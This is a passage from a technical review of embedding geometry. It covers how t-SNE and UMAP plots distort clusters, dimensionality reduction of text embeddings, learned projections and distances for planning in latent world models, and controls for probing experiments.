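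*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) measures cluster separation with the silhouette score. A point's score is its average distance to the nearest other cluster minus its average distance to the rest of its own, divided by the larger of the two. For any dataset and any factor $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an impostor dataset whose silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times as high and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. In a demonstration on measurements of 2,638 blood cells, the real data and an impostor with much weaker clusters gave nearly indistinguishable plots. The impostor kept the order of every point's neighbours, so its clusters were real, though the plot exaggerated them.

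t-SNE plots are least stable when distances concentrate. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from one another and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Different changes led to very different t-SNE plots. Bergam and colleagues also proved that every plot t-SNE can produce can come from a dataset whose points are arbitrarily close to equidistant.

In one study, adding a single point at the centre of a mixture of two high-dimensional Gaussians made the two clusters disappear from the plot. In the two-class model with 2,048 coordinates, such a point would be about 45 units from every other point, while the others are about 64 units from one another, so it would be the nearest neighbour of them all. t-SNE also cannot show an outlier as far from all the other points, and in the same study's experiments it often placed distant outliers inside clusters.

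Other methods also have to distort neighbourhoods to fit them into a plane. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that, for many datasets, no map to a fixed small number of dimensions keeps neighbours close and non-neighbours apart. Hubs are a simple example. In a plane, apart from ties, no point can be among the five nearest neighbours of more than 30 others. In the Inception embeddings of bedroom photographs that Salvy and colleagues examined, the top 1% of points were among the five nearest neighbours of about 64 others on average.

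Tests of UMAP have found similar problems. On images of handwritten digits, *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP placed the 4s and the 1s far apart, although some 4s and 1s look alike and are close in the data. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows that UMAP can produce different plots of the same dataset with the same default settings, some with visible artefacts. Two plots from successive checkpoints may therefore differ even if the embeddings did not change. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) adds that the sizes and relative positions of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots may not reflect the original space.

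De Bodt and colleagues, who include a developer of UMAP, defend such plots as a tool for exploration. Their plots revealed, for example, clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. They recommend treating patterns in a plot as hypotheses and testing them by other means, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) gives the same advice. A claim about class separation should be tested in the original embeddings, for example by measuring nearest-neighbour accuracy on held-out inputs.

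### Tests on trained embeddings

The most favourable recent result for PCA comes from *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* (2026), which tests text retrieval on environmental, social and governance documents. Reducing the embeddings to as few as 16 dimensions rarely worsened the ranking of retrieved documents in English or Italian, and often improved it slightly. The paper's explanation is that the leading components hold the signal and the others contain noise. But the benchmark is easy. Four of the leading models scored between 0.954 and 0.973 on the English data before the reduction, where 1 is a perfect ranking, so a harder collection might show losses that don't appear here.

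Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, compared four kinds of task. They mostly reduced dimensionality by keeping the first few coordinates and discarding the rest. For gte-Qwen2, whose embeddings have 3,584 coordinates, the outcome depended on the task.

| Task | Coordinates kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 8 | Minimal |
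| Clustering | 128 | About 0.8 points |
| Retrieval | 512 | About 1.5 points |

The classification tasks are an especially mild test because most have only two labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews. They also involve training a linear classifier on the reduced vectors, so the scores measure what a probe can find rather than what distances reflect. Clustering does depend on distances, and its results varied between models. Cutting E5-large from 1,024 to 128 coordinates lowered its clustering score by about 13 points. Retrieval and sentence-similarity performance fell steadily for all the models as the number of coordinates shrank.

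The prompt also matters, because these models embed the same text differently for different tasks. For gte-Qwen2, the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 11 with clustering prompts and 36 with prompts for passages to be retrieved. Variance was also spread far less evenly across the dimensions of the clustering embeddings. Both differences suggest that fewer directions matter for clustering, which would explain why it tolerates larger cuts in dimension.

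Keeping random coordinates or using PCA gave broadly the same trends as keeping the first coordinates. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Takeshita and colleagues that randomly removing up to half of the coordinates only slightly worsens retrieval and classification. The two-class model gives a reason to expect this. If the signal is spread over many coordinates, losing a random half multiplies the gap by $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, and a vote over many neighbours can tolerate that reduction.

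However, a reduction that does little harm may also lessen concentration only slightly. If the average squared correlation between standardised coordinates is 0.01, going from 3,584 coordinates to 512 lowers the participation ratio from 97 to 84. For Gaussian embeddings, the standard deviation of the distances then rises from 7.2% of their mean to 7.7%.

Some evaluations can only measure how well a reduction preserves the original neighbours. *ULTRA* (2026), a system that recommends Urdu news articles, needed faster search over about 112,000 articles with 768 coordinates each. It compared PCA with UMAP, an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) and linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels. PCA had the highest overlap between the top results before and after the reduction. Overlap is a good criterion for speeding up a search that already works. But if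 the original neighbours were wrong, a method that corrected them would score worse than one that kept the errors, so a high overlap is no evidence that PCA repaired the distances.

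## Learned projections and trained distances

Random projection and principal component analysis choose directions without using information about how the distances will be used. In the earlier example with 20 lighting directions, the gap between the two classes was only half a standard deviation of the squared distance, even after those directions were removed. Projecting onto the line between the class means raises the gap to about 23 standard deviations, but finding that line requires labels or other evidence about which inputs belong together. A *learned projection* uses such evidence and can make distances far more useful, but it can also show a separation that the embedding does not contain.

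### Ways to learn a distance

The simplest learned distance comes from a linear map $B$ fitted to frozen embeddings:

$$d_B^2(x,y) = \lVert B(x-y)\rVert^2 = (x-y)^\top B^\top B\,(x-y).$$

Whitening, PCA and random projection also have this form, but here $B$ minimises a loss on examples with known relations. A well-known case is Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which is used to look for grammar in language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits a map with 64 rows so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores such a probe by building the minimum spanning tree over the projected words and counting how many of the true links it contains.

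*Metric learning* is the general term for fitting a map, linear or nonlinear, to examples of what should be near and what should be far. A *distance head* is a small network that takes two embeddings and outputs a number, which may change if the embeddings are swapped. Both methods can leave the encoder unchanged. A *distance loss* changes the embedding itself during training so that Euclidean distance becomes more informative. Another option is to keep the embedding and measure the shortest path through a graph of stored embeddings.

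Many recent experiments use world models because planning tests a distance directly. The planner reaches more goals if the distance ranks plans better. Each study sets its own goals, search budgets and training lengths, so success rates are comparable only within a study. On the block-pushing task Push-T, plain LeWorldModel had a 96% success rate in its original paper and 40% in *Time-to-Goal* (Yu and Ye, 2026), where the goals are farther away.

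### Keeping the predictable directions

Jang and Ryoo change only the distance that LeWorldModel's planner minimises. They look for directions whose current value helps predict their later value, because an agent's position persists from one frame to the next and noise in an otherwise empty direction does not.

To find these directions, they fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next embedding $z'$ from the current one $z$. Suppose that every embedding follows a standard Gaussian, as the SIGReg penalty intends, and depends on the past only through the embedding just before it. Then

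$$z' \mid z \sim \mathcal{N}\left(Az,\; I - AA^\top\right).$$

The total covariance is $I$ and the predicted part has covariance $AA^\top$, so the part $A$ cannot predict has covariance $I - AA^\top$. If $A$ multiplies a direction by 0.98 at each step, 4% of the variance in that direction is unpredictable after one step and 18% after five. With a factor of 0.5, the shares are 75% and 99.9%. The planner measures distance only along the $k$ directions with the smallest unpredictable share.

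For a general matrix, those directions could differ between one step and ten steps. Jang and Ryoo therefore require $AA^\top = A^\top A$, which makes $A$ act separately on perpendicular lines and planes and keeps the directions and their order the same at every horizon. In a maze task, an unconstrained matrix gave no gain.

The evaluation covered six tasks with 192-dimensional embeddings, using one set of episodes to choose $k$ and another to measure success. In the harder setting, where goals lie 50 steps away instead of 25, the projection raised success from 60.0% to 96.7% on Two-Room, from 42.0% to 96.7% on a U-shaped maze, and by 15.3 points on a larger maze. Random directions gave no comparable gain at any $k$, so having fewer dimensions does not explain the result. PCA, with $k$ chosen the same way, had a success rate 13.1 points lower than the projection's on average over the six tasks.

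The projection helped little on the other three tasks. On Reacher and Cube it was no better than random directions, and Push-T needed all 192 directions. Each rate comes from 50 episodes, so a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, and differences of a few points between methods could be noise.

Selecting the most predictable directions can fail, as it did in the Cube task. A linear probe on the 32 most predictable directions recovered the block's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96, but nothing about the block's height or the gripper's opening. A probe on 32 random directions recovered height and opening with an $R^2$ of about 0.25. A planner that used only the predictable directions could hardly distinguish a lifted cube from one on the table.

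The method's success also depends on how the world model was trained. Jang and Ryoo retrained the model on Two-Room with other safeguards against collapse. With a different penalty that also pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution, the projection raised success from 40.0% to 98.7%. With no penalty on the distribution of the embeddings, the projection left success unchanged at 52.0%.

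### Distances that follow time

Recorded trajectories show how many steps separate two states, and this costs nothing to label. Yu and Ye use the order of the steps for metric learning on a frozen LeWorldModel. They take triples from one trajectory, made up of an anchor state $a$, a nearer future state $b$ and a farther one $c$, and train a small network $f$ and a scale $\alpha$ with the loss

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + d(a,b) - d(a,c)\right), \qquad d(x,y) = \alpha\,\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert .$$

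The loss is zero once the later state is at least one unit farther from the anchor than the earlier one. The network has about 182,000 parameters, 1.6% as many as the world model, and can be trained without rewards.

Average success over four tasks rose from 32.7% to 63.0%. It rose from 18.0% to 58.7% for a walking robot in a maze, from 40.7% to 78.7% for navigation through four rooms, from 32.0% to 63.3% for Cube and from 40.0% to 51.3% for Push-T. The Cube comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new distance, because the planner using it initially looked two steps ahead and the baseline looked four.

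Yu and Ye also checked how often the distance ranks the earlier of two neighbouring states as farther from the goal. In the four-room task, when the goal was 90 to 110 steps away, Euclidean distance was right 50.3% of the time, no better than chance, and the learned distance 61.5%. This test probably favours the learned distance, because the trajectories came from a planner that was minimising it.

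Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, train the encoder together with a distance head that estimates the number of steps from one state to another:

$$d(x,y) = \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert + \max_k \max\left(0,\; \psi_k(x)-\psi_k(y)\right).$$

Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ are learned features. The second term can change when $x$ and $y$ swap places, which suits tasks where going back is harder than going forward. Training also pushes apart states from different trajectories, though this sometimes separates states that are close.

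On Push-T, the head ranked pairs of states by elapsed time better than Euclidean distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79. But planning succeeded in only 69% of episodes with the head, compared with 86% with Euclidean distance on the same embeddings. Most of the extra failures came after the robot had touched the block. Bai and Xiong think that Euclidean distance keeps the local geometry that matters near contact, while a count of steps blurs it. A learned distance can therefore match its training target well and still be worse for planning.

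The head did better in navigation. On Two-Room, its rank correlation with the true shortest route was 0.71, compared with 0.28 for Euclidean distance, although success differed by only one point because both were near 100%. The result on Reacher depended on the planner's cost. When the cost combined the final state with the average over the trajectory, the head scored 96% and LeWorldModel 94%, but with the final state alone, the head scored 74% and LeWorldModel 86%.

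Jang and Ryoo fitted the same kind of head to a frozen LeWorldModel. Averaged over their six tasks, the head did about as well as their projection, scoring 0.9 points higher in the default setting and 1.7 points higher in the harder one. The projection uses the order of the frames, but it doesn't need step counts as training targets.

### Distances through a graph

You et al. attribute LeWorldModel's planning failures to the curved shape of the set of embeddings. In one Two-Room example, Euclidean distance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true path length for positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. Some places far from the goal had embeddings close to the goal's, and the planner got stuck there. Euclidean distances between points on the closed curve in the section on intrinsic dimension are also reliable only at close range.

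Their remedy uses only short distances. They store a random sample of training embeddings and link two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Each link's length is the Euclidean distance between its two points. To compare a predicted embedding with the goal, they attach each to its four nearest stored points and take the shortest path through the graph. They use the Euclidean distance directly if the prediction and the goal are already within each other's neighbourhood. Requiring links to be mutual also limits the effect of hubs, because a point that appears in hundreds of neighbour lists still gets at most 15 links.

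The graph has no trained parameters, but it might improve planning simply because attaching a prediction to stored points penalises predictions that lie far from the training data. You and colleagues tested this with a control that attaches points in the same way but uses the Euclidean distance between the stored points instead of the path distance. The table gives success rates for the most distant goals.

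| Task | Euclidean distance | Control without paths | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Cube | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Push-T | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the shortest paths, which do not work by hiding errors in the world model's predictions. When You and colleagues replaced the predictor with the simulator, shortest paths still outperformed Euclidean distance, by 100% to 19% on Two-Room and 74% to 38% on Cube. Giving the Euclidean planner four times as many candidate plans raised its score by at most 3.2 points.

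Even with perfect predictions, the graph solved only 36% of the most distant Push-T goals. A gripper just beside a cube and a gripper holding it may have neighbouring embeddings, though only the second can lift the cube. A path through neighbours cannot represent that difference. You et al. also drew all their goals from the world model's training episodes, so the tests do not show how the graph behaves outside its coverage.

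### Training the embedding to match the state

SCALE, Hu and colleagues' method, adds a distance loss to LeWorldModel's training. At each step it samples 4,096 pairs of video frames, half from within short clips and half from different episodes. For each pair it computes the squared distance between the embeddings and the squared distance between the true states, such as the positions and angles that the simulator records. The loss is one minus the correlation between the two sets of squared distances. The simulator's states are needed only during training, and the planner still uses plain Euclidean distance.

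Any improvement in planning from SCALE could come from the state becoming easier to decode rather than from the change in distances. The control is the network with an added state predictor from the earlier section, which uses the same states but no distance loss. The table gives success rates with one search method, averaged over five search budgets, and the rank correlation between embedding distances and state distances on unseen frames.

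| Task | Success: LeWorldModel | Success: state predictor | Success: SCALE | Correlation: LeWorldModel | Correlation: state predictor | Correlation: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Reacher | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Cube | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Two-Room | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
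| PointMaze | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

SCALE gained between 2.5 and 10.2 points over LeWorldModel and beat the control on four of the five tasks. With a second search method, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 points. All of these figures pool two training runs. Two-Room provides the clearest evidence that the distance itself helps, since the control gained less than one point there.

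Push-T is the exception. SCALE raised the correlation more there than on any other task, but the control, whose correlation barely changed, planned slightly better than SCALE. The control also recovered the block's pose more accurately and had a slightly lower prediction error, and both probably help with precise pushing. Across tasks, then, the rise in correlation poorly predicts the gain in success.

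A theorem in the same paper helps to explain why. Suppose the planner chooses among $M$ candidate plans, its predictions are exact, and $\rho$ is the correlation between embedding distances to the goal and state distances to the goal over those candidates. The state that the chosen plan reaches is then worse than the best available one, in squared distance to the goal, by at most

$$2 s_q \sqrt{M(1-\rho)},$$

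where $s_q$ is the standard deviation of the squared state distances. With 300 candidates, guaranteeing a choice within one standard deviation of the best takes a correlation of at least 0.9992. This is a worst case, and typical choices are better, but a correlation of 0.8 over many pairs guarantees almost nothing about the one candidate that the planner picks.

The weight of the distance loss matters too. In a single run on PointMaze, the success rate was 91.7% with a weight of 0.03, 83.4% with the standard weight of 0.1, and 75.2% with a weight of 1, compared with 80.2% without the loss.

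### Ranking the plans that a planner considers

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, measure the property that planning depends on more directly. For each of 30 start-goal pairs, they draw 64 random plans, execute each in the simulator, and compute the rank correlation between the model's predicted embedding distance and the real distance to the goal.

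They then trained versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T for one epoch each. One had an extra loss for predicting the action between two consecutive embeddings. Another, their own method, also predicted the action from the current embedding and the goal's. Linear probes for the state and the actions gave $R^2$ values within 0.03 of one another across the versions, but planning performance differed sharply.

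| Version | Rank correlation, random plans | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| With the first extra loss | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| With both extra losses | 0.41 | 92.7% |

The rank correlation shows a difference that the probes do not, but it does not explain all of it. The last two versions rank random plans equally well, yet their success rates differ by almost 29 points. Each version was trained only once, so part of the difference could be chance. The advantage also shrank with training. After ten epochs the full method reached 98.7%, compared with the 96% that Maes and colleagues published for LeWorldModel.

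Wang and colleagues also measured the correlation later in the search, after the planner had narrowed its candidates. It fell from 0.40 among random plans to 0.04 among the final 30 for LeWorldModel, and from 0.54 to −0.01 for the full method. Every version could separate good plans from bad ones, but none could reliably rank the best. Any diagnostic that averages over random pairs has the same limit, because nearest-neighbour search and planning depend on comparisons among the closest few candidates.

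### What a fitted projection measures

A planner that reaches more goals with a learned projection or distance has improved, whatever the reason. Diagnosing the embedding this way is harder, because a good score may come from fitting the projection or distance rather than from the embedding.

In the model of two classes with equal noise in 2,048 directions, a fitted projection can make identical classes look well separated. Suppose a researcher estimates the line between the class means from ten labelled embeddings per class and projects those embeddings onto it. If the true means are 8 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the projected means will be about 21.8 apart. If the classes are identical, the projected means will still be about 20.2 apart, because the fitted line follows chance differences between the samples. On new embeddings, the gaps are about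 2.9 for the distinct classes and 0 for the identical ones. With a hundred embeddings per class, the corresponding gaps are 10.2 and 6.4 on the fitted data, and 6.2 and 0 on new data.

Scoring the projection on new inputs is therefore the most important control. The split has to separate inputs rather than pairs, because a hundred inputs make 4,950 pairs, and holding out a random fifth of them leaves nearly every input in both parts. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so each episode should fall entirely on one side of the split, as in Jang and Ryoo's state probes.

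A flexible map can do well even on held-out data by learning regularities that have little to do with the embedding. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes *control tasks* to test for this. A control task gives each word type a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy on the real task.

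*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because the best model for one is a lookup table, and because a word such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb, would have only one label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the network's weights are random, so this accuracy depends on the embedding as well as on the probe. Selectivity is still a useful comparison, but it does not cleanly subtract the probe's contribution to accuracy.

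Shuffling labels example by example is a different test. The shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new inputs, so accuracy on those inputs should fall to chance, as it did in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), where it was 48.75%. A higher score suggests a leak between the training and test data or a mistake in the scoring. This test gives little information about how flexible the probe is. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, examines flexibility by widening the probe step by step and comparing the gain on true labels with the gain on shuffled ones.

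| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| New inputs, split by input or episode | The projection fits noise in the sample |
| Labels shuffled example by example | A leak or a scoring error produces the result |
| Fixed random label for each word or category | The map memorises categories |
| Random vectors in place of embeddings | The map scores well from the distribution of labels alone |
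| Random directions, same number kept | Any reduction of dimension would help as much |
| The same network before training | The input or the architecture supplies the structure, not the training |

A random projection is not a chance baseline, because it retains part of the embedding. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about its control, which compresses each hidden state to 64 random combinations of coordinates. To correct for chance performance, *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) trains probes on random vectors and subtracts their score. An untrained network is not a chance baseline either, because its embeddings still carry a good deal of information about the input. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on one layer of the language model ELMo tagged parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random baseline representation,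 but with much higher selectivity.

A failed fit is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its summary of this literature that a failed fit shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that layer.

### Refitting at each checkpoint

A projection fitted at epoch 5 may not suit the embedding at epoch 50. If the network has rotated the line between two classes by 60 degrees, the old projection keeps only half the gap, although the classes are as far apart as before. Fitting a new projection at each checkpoint avoids this, but the projection then changes along with the embedding, and learned distances from different checkpoints are no longer in the same unit.

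Refitting also distorts the curve when there are few samples. Suppose training doubles the distance between the class means from 8 to 16 in the two-class model with ten embeddings per class. On new data, the gap measured with the refitted projection grows more than threefold, from 2.9 to 9.9, because a larger gap also makes the right direction easier to find. With a hundred embeddings per class, the measured gap grows 2.4-fold, and with a thousand, the growth is close to the true factor of 2. Removing this distortion requires using many inputs at every checkpoint, not just the same number.

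The usual compromise is to refit the projection at every checkpoint with the same procedure. The inputs, the split, the number of rows, the penalty and the length of the fit should stay the same. *Beyond Fixed Directions* does this to compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning, fitting a separate probe for each layer and model with the same cross-validation splits throughout. Standardising the embeddings before each fit keeps a change of scale from altering the effect of the penalty. The score should be unitless, such as accuracy on new inputs or the share of tree links recovered.

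Some researchers instead train one probe alongside the network, so that it follows the changing embedding. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) compared this with a new probe fitted to the final frozen features. The probe trained alongside the network reached 80.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, while the new probe reached 79.8% and 47.3%. The differences were small, but a new probe is safer when the embedding is still changing quickly.

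### When a learned projection is justified

A learned projection can test whether a simple map can extract a property from an embedding. It cannot replace the Euclidean distance as a diagnostic when a planner, a search engine or a nearest-neighbour vote uses that distance, as the results of Hu and colleagues' state predictor show. A report should therefore give both the raw and the learned distance.

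A learned projection should be as simple as the question allows, and its number of dimensions should be chosen using validation data. Its score on new inputs should exceed those of the relevant controls by more than the spread across training seeds. When checkpoints are compared, the fitting procedure must stay fixed, and the result should hold when the number of labelled inputs doubles. If it doesn't, the scores across checkpoints still depend on how the projection was fitted.

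A projection meant to improve performance should be judged differently, by its success on new tasks against a baseline with equal tuning and computation. Controls with random labels or untrained networks are unnecessary, because the projection and encoder work together in the finished system and it doesn't matter which one supplies the separation. The training signal must also match the task. Step counts suit navigation better than pushing a block, and training for predictability discards the height of a cube. The training data must cover the situations in which the system will be used.

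Reducing computation can be reason enough to train embeddings that still work when shortened. *AdANNS* (Rege, Kusupati and colleagues, 2023) uses embeddings from Matryoshka training, which applies the same loss to the first 8, 16, 32 and more coordinates at once, so that a short prefix works as an embedding by itself. With all 2,048 coordinates, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet was 70.97%, against 71.19% for an ordinary embedding. Searching with short prefixes first and longer ones later was up to 90 times faster than a standard index at the same accuracy. Shortening ordinary embeddings after training, by singular value decomposition or random projection, did not preserve distances well enough to achieve this.
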